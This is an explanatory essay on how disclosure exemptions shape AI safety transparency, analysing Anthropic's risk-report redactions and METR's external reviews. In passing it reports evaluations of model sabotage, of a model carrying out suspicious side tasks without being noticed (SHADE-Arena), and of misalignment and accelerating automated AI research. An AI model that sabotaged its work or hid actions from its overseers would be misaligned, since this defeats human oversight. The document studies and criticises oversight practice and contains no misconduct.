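# Disclosure exemptions and AI safety transparency: trade secrets, litigation and legal compliance

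## What disclosure exemptions are and how they work

A disclosure exemption lets someone who is required or has promised to publish information leave some of it out on specified grounds. Such exemptions are common wherever governments or investors demand information from companies, including chemical manufacturers, drug makers and firms listed on stock exchanges. They matter in artificial intelligence because much of what outsiders know about the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models comes from the companies that train them, called frontier developers. These companies publish accounts of their models' risks, some by choice and some because a law requires it. Nearly every such promise or law also lets the developer withhold some information.

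Most of this information reaches the public in four kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. The research organisation METR compared three frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they set conditions for halting development if the developer's safeguards proved insufficient. A system card accompanies a model's release and reports the results of the developer's tests. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risks its current models pose. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promises to publish one every three to six months. Each report is to cover every model Anthropic has released and some that it uses only internally, and to explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. An incident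 report describes a single event in which a model caused harm or came close to it. Developers have less reason to withhold information from a framework, which consists mostly of intentions and discloses little, than from a risk report, which can reveal how they train their models, or an incident report, which can become evidence in a lawsuit.

### The grounds for withholding

Developers most often invoke trade secrets. The US federal definition, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), has two requirements. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Until 2016 the definition referred instead to what "the public" knew. Under the current wording, a safety test that all the large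 AI companies already know is not a trade secret, even if nobody else knows it. The official comment on the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985), a model statute for the American states, makes the same point about a way of casting metal that every foundry knows and the general public does not.

The definition is otherwise very wide. It expressly includes "methods, techniques, processes, procedures", and it applies regardless of how much the information matters to anyone else. The securities law test of materiality, by contrast, depends on whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists what an AI company could claim under the definition: model architecture, training data, computing resources, research ideas, and even the fact that the company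 is pursuing a particular capability. Test procedures also fit easily. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a new and highly efficient safety test, which a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise alone. The developer could redact the entire procedure and still comply fully with a law that requires it to describe its testing, leaving readers with a result and no way to tell what produced it.

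Failed experiments can also qualify as trade secrets. Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025) recounts that the older American rule, set out in a 1939 legal digest, required the owner to use the secret, which ruled out knowledge of what does not work. The Uniform Act dropped that requirement, and its comment gives the example of "lengthy and expensive research which proves that a certain process will not work". In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld a $70 million verdict for a heart valve maker, partly because the company was still using its past discoveries about what worked and what did not. A developer's finding that a safeguard fails under pressure, or that a training method makes a model more likely to deceive, would plausibly qualify too, and may be what an outside reader most needs to know.

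Courts do put a brake on such claims. Jones Day notes that judges often ask for more detail when the alleged secret is a negative one, and that a California federal court in 2019 found a claim to a company's "positive and negative learnings" too vague to proceed. But that brake works only in litigation, where an opponent can make the owner spell out what it is claiming. A developer that redacts its own report meets no such opponent unless somebody has the power to challenge it. Hattingh's observation is that trade secret status often gets settled only in court, so that until then a company has every incentive to treat a possible secret as a real one. (American law also treats trade secrets as property, which gives their owners a constitutional argument against forced publication.)

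Legal privilege is the right to keep lawyer–client communications, and material prepared for a lawsuit, from opponents and the public. If a developer's model harms a customer and the developer asks its lawyers to find out why, their memorandum may be the fullest account of the incident, and the company can decline to publish it. The holder can lose privilege by showing the material to an outsider, which lawyers call waiver. Under the comment on the Uniform Act, an owner may disclose a trade secret to employees and licensees under controls and keep its protection, so a developer can normally let an outside expert read one under a confidentiality agreement. Sharing a privileged memorandum in the same way may waive the privilege, depending on the court.

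Anthropic's policy contains a clause that seems to address this problem, although it does not use the word "privilege". In some circumstances, the company commits to sending its risk report to an external reviewer, which reads the unpublished version and comments on it publicly. Anthropic may remove material even from that version if sharing it "would endanger our legal right to treat it as confidential". It expects to do this rarely, and says that sensitivity alone, or the risk of a leak, would not justify removing material.

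The compliance ground covers information that a developer withholds because it says another law or a contract forbids its release. Anthropic names export controls, national security restrictions and contractual obligations to third parties. For example, a developer that has tested a model with a government laboratory might be unable to publish the results without breaking secrecy rules. Statutes and contracts deserve different treatment, because a developer must follow export law but negotiates its own contracts, and may have agreed to the confidentiality terms that it later cites as a reason not to disclose.

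Security and public safety are usually a fourth ground alongside these three. Anthropic reserves the right to leave out information that people could exploit to cause harm and, separately, to withhold information to protect individuals' privacy. The safety ground is often justified. A precise account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would help people who want to build one. But the safety ground is also odd, because it withholds information from the same people it is meant to protect. It also overlaps with the other grounds. Details of how a safeguard works may be both dangerous to publish and commercially valuable, so a developer can cite the public's interest to justify a redaction that also serves its own.

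### The Seoul wording and five questions

An early and influential disclosure exemption for frontier developers appears in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed initially, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They promised "public transparency" about how they carry out their other commitments, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information to ...", according to the text in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

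That last phrase means that commercial sensitivity alone does not justify silence. The company has to weigh it against what society would gain from knowing. On paper, this is more demanding than a plain trade secret exemption, which gives no weight to the public's need to know. It is grammatically unclear whether the phrase also applies to "increase risk". If it does not, any increase in risk, however slight, excuses a company from publishing. The signatories also agreed that they should give "more detailed information which cannot be shared publicly" to trusted actors, including their home governments, but only "as appropriate". *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses the question this leaves open.

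Wording of this sort tells a reader rather little about how an exemption will operate. Five questions get further:

1. What may the publisher withhold? An exemption for trade secrets that are irrelevant to safety is far narrower than an exemption for trade secrets.
2. Who decides whether a passage qualifies? Usually the publisher does, at least to begin with, since nobody else has read the passage.
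3. Is the gap marked? A redaction removes a passage from a published document and shows that something has gone. An unmarked omission leaves no sign that anything is missing.
4. Who sees the full text? It may be a regulator, an external reviewer, a few hundred employees, or nobody outside a small team.
5. Who can overrule the decision? Someone who reads everything but cannot order publication can object, and that may be all.

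The Seoul commitments are fairly thorough only about what a company may withhold. Each company decides for itself whether withholding information is proportionate, and no one can overrule a bad decision. The text does not require companies to mark what they have left out. Governments may see more, but the commitments don't specify when or in what form. This is unsurprising in a voluntary statement that sixteen companies from several countries had to agree to sign. But it means that the proportionality test, which looks like the strictest part of the promise, depends entirely on the good faith of the companies that benefit from reading it leniently.

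### Why silence normally counts against a company

Economists have a well-known argument, called unravelling, that a reader learns a great deal from a gap in a disclosure. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, both made this argument.

Suppose sellers know the quality of their products, can prove it at no cost, and may stay silent but may not lie. Quality ranges from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. If buyers first value any silent seller's product at the average, 0.5, every seller whose quality is above 0.5 does better by disclosing it. The sellers who remain silent now average 0.25, so buyers lower their estimate to 0.25, and every seller above that has a reason to disclose. The next estimate is 0.125, and this continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain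 by disclosing. Milgrom describes the buyer's final attitude as "extreme skepticism", meaning the buyer assumes that a seller withholds only very unfavourable information. The seller's best reply is to disclose everything.

Applied to AI, the argument implies that if a developer published most of its safety tests but left out the one on biological weapons, readers would expect the worst about that test, so no law would be needed to make the developer publish it. But Milgrom's argument requires that readers can detect any withholding. A black bar on the page meets this condition, but an unmarked omission doesn't, because readers who don't know that a test took place can't hold its absence against the developer.

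Later theorists considered companies that might have a reason other than bad news to stay silent. Verrecchia, in 1983, supposed that disclosure costs the company something, for example because competitors use what it reveals. If quality again runs evenly from 0 to 1 and disclosure costs 0.1, companies below 0.2 stay silent. A company at exactly 0.2 would net 0.1 by publishing, the same as the average quality of the silent companies. Silence is still bad news, but it is less informative, because the reader can no longer tell the worst company from one that is just poor.

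Dye (1985) instead assumed that some managers have no information to disclose and cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the mathematics in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that unravelling also fails in several later models when the sender cannot prove a lack of evidence.

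These two lines of work are special cases of the model in *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), which gives each company a disclosure cost that outsiders cannot observe. The result is Verrecchia's model if the cost is the same for every company, and Dye's if it is zero for some and infinite for others. The grounds for withholding fit this model quite well. A trade secret resembles a finite cost, because the developer could publish but would be harmed by doing so, while a legal prohibition resembles an infinite one. In both cases the exemption gives readers an innocent explanation for silence, and a developer with something to hide can take advantage of that.

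### A worked example

How much shelter an exemption provides can be calculated. Let the safety quality of developers run evenly from 0 to 1, and let a share q of them be truly unable to disclose, whatever their quality. The others can disclose freely and want readers to think well of them. Readers see who is silent but not why, so they credit every silent developer with the average quality of the silent group. A developer that is free to speak will therefore do so only if its quality is at least equal to that average. Call the average t. The silent group consists of the share q, whose quality averages one half, and of those free developers that fall below t, whose quality averages t/2. Hence

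t = [q × ½ + (1 − q) × t × t/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q) × t]

which simplifies to q(1 − t)² = t², and so to

t = √q / (1 + √q).

The equation that Bertomeu and colleagues adapt from Jung and Kwon gives the same threshold when the cost of disclosure is zero and quality is uniformly distributed. The silent group then makes up √q of the total, and a fraction 1 − √q of that group has no valid reason for silence.

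| Share with a valid reason (q) | Threshold for silence (t) | Silent developers per 100 | Of these, no valid reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.04 | 1/6 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 1/11 | 10 | 9 |

The share of developers who stay silent is the square root of the share who have a valid reason to, so silence falls slowly as valid reasons become rarer. When 25% of developers have a valid reason, 50% are silent, and half of those have no valid reason. When 4% have one, 20% are silent, and four fifths of those have no valid reason. When only 1% have one, 10% are silent, so each developer with a valid reason provides cover for nine without one.

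This hurts developers with a genuine reason to withhold information. Their quality averages one half, but readers rate them at one third in the first case and one sixth in the second. Companies without a genuine reason average one sixth and one twelfth, so readers rate them at twice their actual quality. An honest developer with real secrets therefore has a selfish reason to let someone confirm that the secrets are real.

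The example rests on strong assumptions. Readers know q and how quality is distributed. Companies that disclose do so truthfully, at no cost, and all at once, and they care only about what readers think of them now. Whether a company has a valid reason is unrelated to its quality. Readers can see that a company is silent but cannot check the reason it gives.

Several of these assumptions fit AI developers badly. Nobody knows what share of trade secret claims in safety reports would survive a challenge. Developers also choose which passages to redact, so they can publish the flattering parts of an evaluation and withhold the rest. It is also doubtful that a developer's reason for withholding information is independent of its model's quality, especially under the public safety exemption, because a more dangerous model gives its developer more information that is truly too dangerous to publish.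 In that case, even an honest redaction is evidence that the model is more dangerous. Bertomeu and colleagues allow for this link in their general model, but their empirical test uses companies' earnings forecasts, which are very different from safety evaluations.

The effect of disclosure costs is less certain than the simple models suggest. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* that if readers imperfectly understand what a company publishes, companies may disclose everything despite a small cost. At higher costs, two outcomes are possible, and in one of them disclosure increases as the cost rises. This result complicates the comparison with trade secrets more than it complicates the worked example. When the only friction is doubt about whether the company has anything to disclose, they still find a single outcome.

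The assumption about checking has the largest effect on the result. If a trusted outsider could read the full text and confirm, at no cost, which developers have a valid reason, readers would rate those developers at their true average of one half. Developers that stayed silent without confirmation would have no innocent explanation, and unravelling would start again among them. Without such a checker, readers discover unjustified withholding only by occasional accident. Jung and Kwon describe a case in which bad news reaches investors from another source and managers then produce information showing that things are less bad than feared. Investors can then conclude that the managers had been withholding that information.

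## Anthropic's risk reports and the outside review of their redactions

Anthropic has been testing outside review since October 2025. METR reads unpublished versions of the company's risk assessments and publishes its opinion of the conclusions and the gaps. This practice began before the rules for it, which are now in sections 3.5 and 3.6 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026.

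### The redaction rules

In section 3.5, Anthropic promises to "aim to minimize redactions" and names four grounds for making them: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The list begins "include but are not limited to", so Anthropic could redact on other grounds without breaking the policy. The intellectual property ground is wider than trade secrecy because it extends to "other confidential business information", which need not meet either part of the federal definition of a trade secret. The section does not require Anthropic to weigh its commercial interests against the reader's need to know, which the Seoul signatories agreed to do. Only the external reviewer, if there is one, weighs the two.

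The rule on marking redactions is stricter. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has had to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version. It aims to give a short reason for each, though it warns that the reason will often be very general. It adds that its previous report already met this standard. Readers therefore know where text is missing, as the unravelling argument requires. But the duty covers only text removed from the full report, so it doesn't apply to evidence that Anthropic never included.

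Until the same update, Anthropic promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises the full text to at least 200 of them and a minimally redacted version to other staff with that clearance, because some information may be both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely.

Section 3.6 deals with outsiders. An external reviewer receives a private version of the report, comments on its reasoning, and judges the redactions on four points:

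- **Scope:** the general nature and extent of what Anthropic removed.
- **Justification:** whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether Anthropic gave the public's interest in openness fair weight against its own legitimate interests.
- **Materiality:** whether any redaction bears on a substantive disagreement between the reviewer and Anthropic.

The materiality test covers only disagreements, which leaves a gap. Suppose a reviewer finds the published argument weak, then reads a redacted passage and changes its mind. The reviewer no longer disagrees with Anthropic, so on the literal wording the redaction is not material, even though a sceptical outsider would need that passage more than any other.

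Reviewers may publish anything except confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, and this includes complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. They cannot order Anthropic to publish a passage. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its selection must be approved by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the company's board.

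Anthropic can remove a passage even from the reviewers' version if the law forbids sharing it, or if sharing it would endanger the legal right to keep it confidential, as showing a reviewer the company's privileged legal advice might. Nobody who is free to comment in public could then apply the four tests to that passage.

### When Anthropic must have a report reviewed

Anthropic says it will "work toward" regular external review and calls the arrangement an experiment. It commits to a review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

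A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is reached if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Doubling means two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if the effective scale of training would normally grow 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled pace.

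A report is significantly redacted if the redactions remove information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important", so that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree. This resembles the securities law test of materiality, with a safety researcher in place of the investor. The chief executive, the board, the Trust and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) can each make this finding. Outside readers have no say in it, but Anthropic points out that many employees will have read the unredacted version and can object.

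This finding is awkward for a company to make, since its officers would be admitting that the public cannot tell whether their report is right. But only one of the four parties has to make it. The Trust can also request a review when neither condition holds, although that review may be private. Anthropic (2026) added this power to the policy in April.

The first condition was hypothetical until this autumn. At the start of November, Anthropic stated in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment behind those findings. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future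 models.

The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last. If Anthropic treats the models in it as highly capable, the report must be reviewed only if someone at the company or the Trust calls it significantly redacted. Whether the models count as highly capable is not quite settled, because the definition applies to a model, whereas Anthropic's declaration concerned its pace of progress and models it has yet to build. Anthropic could therefore say that it has met the threshold but that no model in the report has. This reading is strained, but the text allows it.

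However, a table elsewhere in the policy lists risk reports "subject to external review" by at least one disinterested party among Anthropic's plans for this threshold, without mentioning redactions. A footnote describes that column of the table as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, so the two conditions probably still apply.

Anthropic also controls the threshold, and has edited it twice since February. In April it clarified what "doubling" referred to. In July it excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic argues that the threshold should capture runaway acceleration, which is a fair reason for the July edit, but that edit also changed what triggers compulsory review.

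### Two reports on sabotage

Anthropic (2025) released its first risk report as a pilot, to practice for duties that it might later take on. The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low and described the redactions as relatively small. The redacted passages covered Anthropic's training data filtering, its training methods, the differences between model generations, and the state of some internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that the rest of the text was intact. METR also accepted Anthropic's two reasons for the redactions,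 preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information, and thought that publishing the passages would have done little for transparency or safety.

Some redactions affected METR's conclusions. Anthropic had removed its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, and that Opus 4.1 was not dramatically more capable than Opus 4. METR asked for a summary. In the final version, Anthropic explained that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed, but it did not tell readers what this evidence showed.

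METR thought these redactions appropriate and said they were the only ones material to its assessment. It also reported that its agreement about Opus 4.1 rested on redacted information, although the materiality test, read literally, covers only disagreements and did not require METR to report this. So a redaction can pass the balance test and still leave the public unable to check a conclusion.

The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, and METR says Anthropic had dealt with many of the rest. METR also had Anthropic fill in a checklist of assumptions that METR's verdict depended on, but METR could publish only the questions, not the answers.

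Anthropic published a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. The company had found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached an older version of the research threshold, and had promised sabotage reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March.

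This time there were five redactions, each with a footnote. Anthropic gave "intellectual property protection" as the reason for four. METR, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), considered these labels appropriate overall, but noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic labeled the fifth "public safety reasons", which METR would have changed to "public safety and operational security reasons". METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving public understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside.

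These corrections are small, but only a reader of the full text can tell whether a redaction covers "intellectual property", which suggests a legal right, or "commercially sensitive" information, which means only that the company prefers not to disclose it.

Anthropic gave METR information beyond the five redactions by answering more than two dozen of its questions. METR did not examine whether the answers belonged in the report. One answer concerned an automated scan of Anthropic's training environments for anything that would reward power-seeking. The scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, and Anthropic had made a basic check of those by hand. This and other details led METR to downgrade an issue from significant to minor.

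In another answer, Anthropic told METR that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological problems. Anthropic said Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than the reported score implied. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

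None of this was marked as a redaction in the report. Several of the answers were reassuring, so a reader who had assumed the worst about every omission would have been too pessimistic. The public knows about these answers only because METR described them in its review.

### A report with no redactions to assess

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that section and published two versions of its review in May, one for the report as it stood and one for the report as Anthropic was expected to correct it (METR, 2026).

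METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) called the published evidence "inadequate" to establish the section's conclusion, even though the section had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. The number of redactions therefore doesn't reliably measure openness, since by that count this would be the most open of the reports.

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so every respondent could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%.

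Five of the 16 chose a different answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR wrote that a more accurate summary was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say. METR also saw the questionnaire, which was introduced to staff as a main input to ruling the danger level "out or in" and included a table that referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought such wording could nudge people towards low answers, an objection that readers with only Anthropic's summary could not have raised.

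METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely for reasons from outside the report. It had run its own tests of the model, and Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research. Anthropic's private evidence helped, but METR said it would not have been enough. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

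The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness. METR found the five in the Opus 4.6 report nearly harmless, while the February section had none for it to assess and did not support its own main claim. The number also depends on how a company drafts its report. If Anthropic had included the whole questionnaire and redacted it, it would have had to mark the redaction and give a reason. It summarised the results instead, so it had no redaction to mark, although readers learned no more about the questions than they would have from a fully redacted copy.

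This also weakens the trigger for compulsory review. Only redactions can make a report count as significantly redacted, so a report like February's could never qualify, however little of it a reader could verify. Other rules in the policy partly make up for this. Anthropic must include its evaluation results in every risk report, and external reviewers must say whether the information is sufficient, although the second rule helps only if a review takes place.

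### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its August *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August, covering its models as of 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low and disclosed an unreleased internal model, Model 2.

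METR reviewed two sections separately. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version, and the reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

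METR had much better access for the section on automated research. It read the private version alongside extensive internal data as part of a wider study published the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted from that study most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but calls it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold at the time.

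*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

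The public sentence was accurate as a central estimate, since a factor of 1.97 is below the threshold of 2. But if the indicator tracks progress in the sense that the policy uses, 1.97 is very close to the threshold. In Anthropic's own example, a pace of 1.97 would turn the normal 9-fold yearly growth into about 76-fold growth, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to separate those two numbers with any confidence, as Anthropic acknowledged in the private version. Someone who read only the public version would have concluded that the company was below the threshold, when the private version indicated that it might be above it.

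Marking redactions does not solve this problem, because a mark shows only that text is missing. Only someone with both versions can notice that the remaining sentence is more confident than the original. It is also hard to see what a competitor could have learned from the doubt that was removed. Anthropic had already published that AI was speeding up its research, and roughly by how much. Admitting that the factor might exceed two would have revealed nothing about how the company achieved the speedup.

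Anthropic's policy is to ask reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. The correction came in METR's two reviews, published 67 and 83 days after the report. Until then, readers had only the public wording on a question that determines whether review is mandatory.

### How far the reviews can be trusted

There is still a good case for the system. Anthropic had not declared the threshold met when any of these reports came out, so the present policy would not have required a review of any of them. METR published harsh findings about the February report when Anthropic could have vetoed them. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which made the veto harder to use because readers would have noticed if no review had appeared. For the November review, the only right METR lists for Anthropic is to redact non-public information. METR kept the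 right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing.

Redaction also makes it easier for Anthropic to write a candid private report, since it knows that competitors won't read the sensitive parts. Some of what it does publish is embarrassing. In the August report, it disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) writes that he had doubted the value of the reports but changed his mind after reading the August one. He had not expected Anthropic to volunteer so many of its mistakes, though he approves only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

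The reviews can only partly satisfy that condition, because the system still relies on self-reporting. Anthropic writes both the public report and the private one that METR checks it against. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal report. In the February review, METR had to rely on summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees to judge whether the company had pressured them. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests even in the much deeper study this autumn. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

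The filters on the contractor chats were still off in February, when Anthropic published its first full Risk Report. A reviewer assessing redactions could have found the lapse only if Anthropic had already known about it and included it in the private version. METR's February review did not cover the sections on chemical and biological weapons anyway, and its two reviews of the August report dealt with misalignment and automated research. Under version 3.4, Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one of them. This lets specialists review the sections they understand best, but it may also mean that no outsider reads the whole report.

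## The METR assessment of November 2026 and the UK Parliament's request for the full text

METR's reviews of the risk reports depended heavily on what Anthropic had chosen to write down. For its November 2026 assessment, METR spent eleven weeks gathering evidence inside the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so METR published its conclusions without it. A UK House of Commons committee has since asked twice for the full text, and Anthropic has refused one of those requests.

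### The terms for evaluators inside the company

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still require redactions.

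Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead read this information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. They should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally.

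Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to working with outside auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic summarises it, the pledge does not specify what an evaluator may read or publish. A company could presumably keep the pledge while giving its evaluator far less access than METR had, or redacting far more.

METR began its assessment two months before the October announcement. The redaction terms were those of METR's November review of the August risk report. Anthropic could cut anything non-public without showing that publication would do harm, and METR could say when a cut mattered. According to Brinsa, METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

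Anthropic's right to decline individual requests for data is in one respect stronger than its right to redact, because a refusal also weakens METR's own judgment. METR has read any passage that Anthropic redacts and can still take it into account, but it never sees the data that Anthropic declines to provide. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR told readers that the check had been planned and dropped, but it had not yet reached any conclusion that could be redacted.

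### What METR measured

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Its own list of what Anthropic provided, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also includes measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

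Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

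The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025 the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

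This range, from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3, includes Anthropic's own threshold of a factor of two. In the policy's example of 9-fold yearly growth, a factor of 1.3 would produce about 17-fold growth and a factor of 3 would produce 729-fold growth. The conversion is rough because METR measured benchmark scores, but the two ends of the range still imply very different growth.

METR's access to unreleased models improved even the published part of its analysis. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, and METR was able to publish the trend that includes them. Without the right to redact, Anthropic might never have let METR collect those scores.

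### What Anthropic cut

The redactions allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not describe publicly includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much the models improve because of better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says the table or the surrounding text covers every redaction important to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, which is much better than an unmarked omission, but they don't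 know what it showed.

The central estimate shows how this affects readers. Anyone can examine the benchmark analysis, see that it gives 1.9 under one set of assumptions and 1.1 under another, and argue about which assumptions are better. But readers can't work out why METR settled on a figure around two when several published alternatives are lower. METR's judgment rested on more than benchmarks, and the algorithmic progress estimates may be part of the reason. Those estimates would strengthen the case considerably if they independently supported a figure of two, but if they varied as widely as the benchmark results, the figure would rest mainly on METR's judgment.

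Readers have even less information about bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz, one of METR's central conclusions is that it observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but he complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Whether such limits exist is arguably the most important question in the assessment, because a speedup that will soon run out is much less dangerous than one that reinforces itself.

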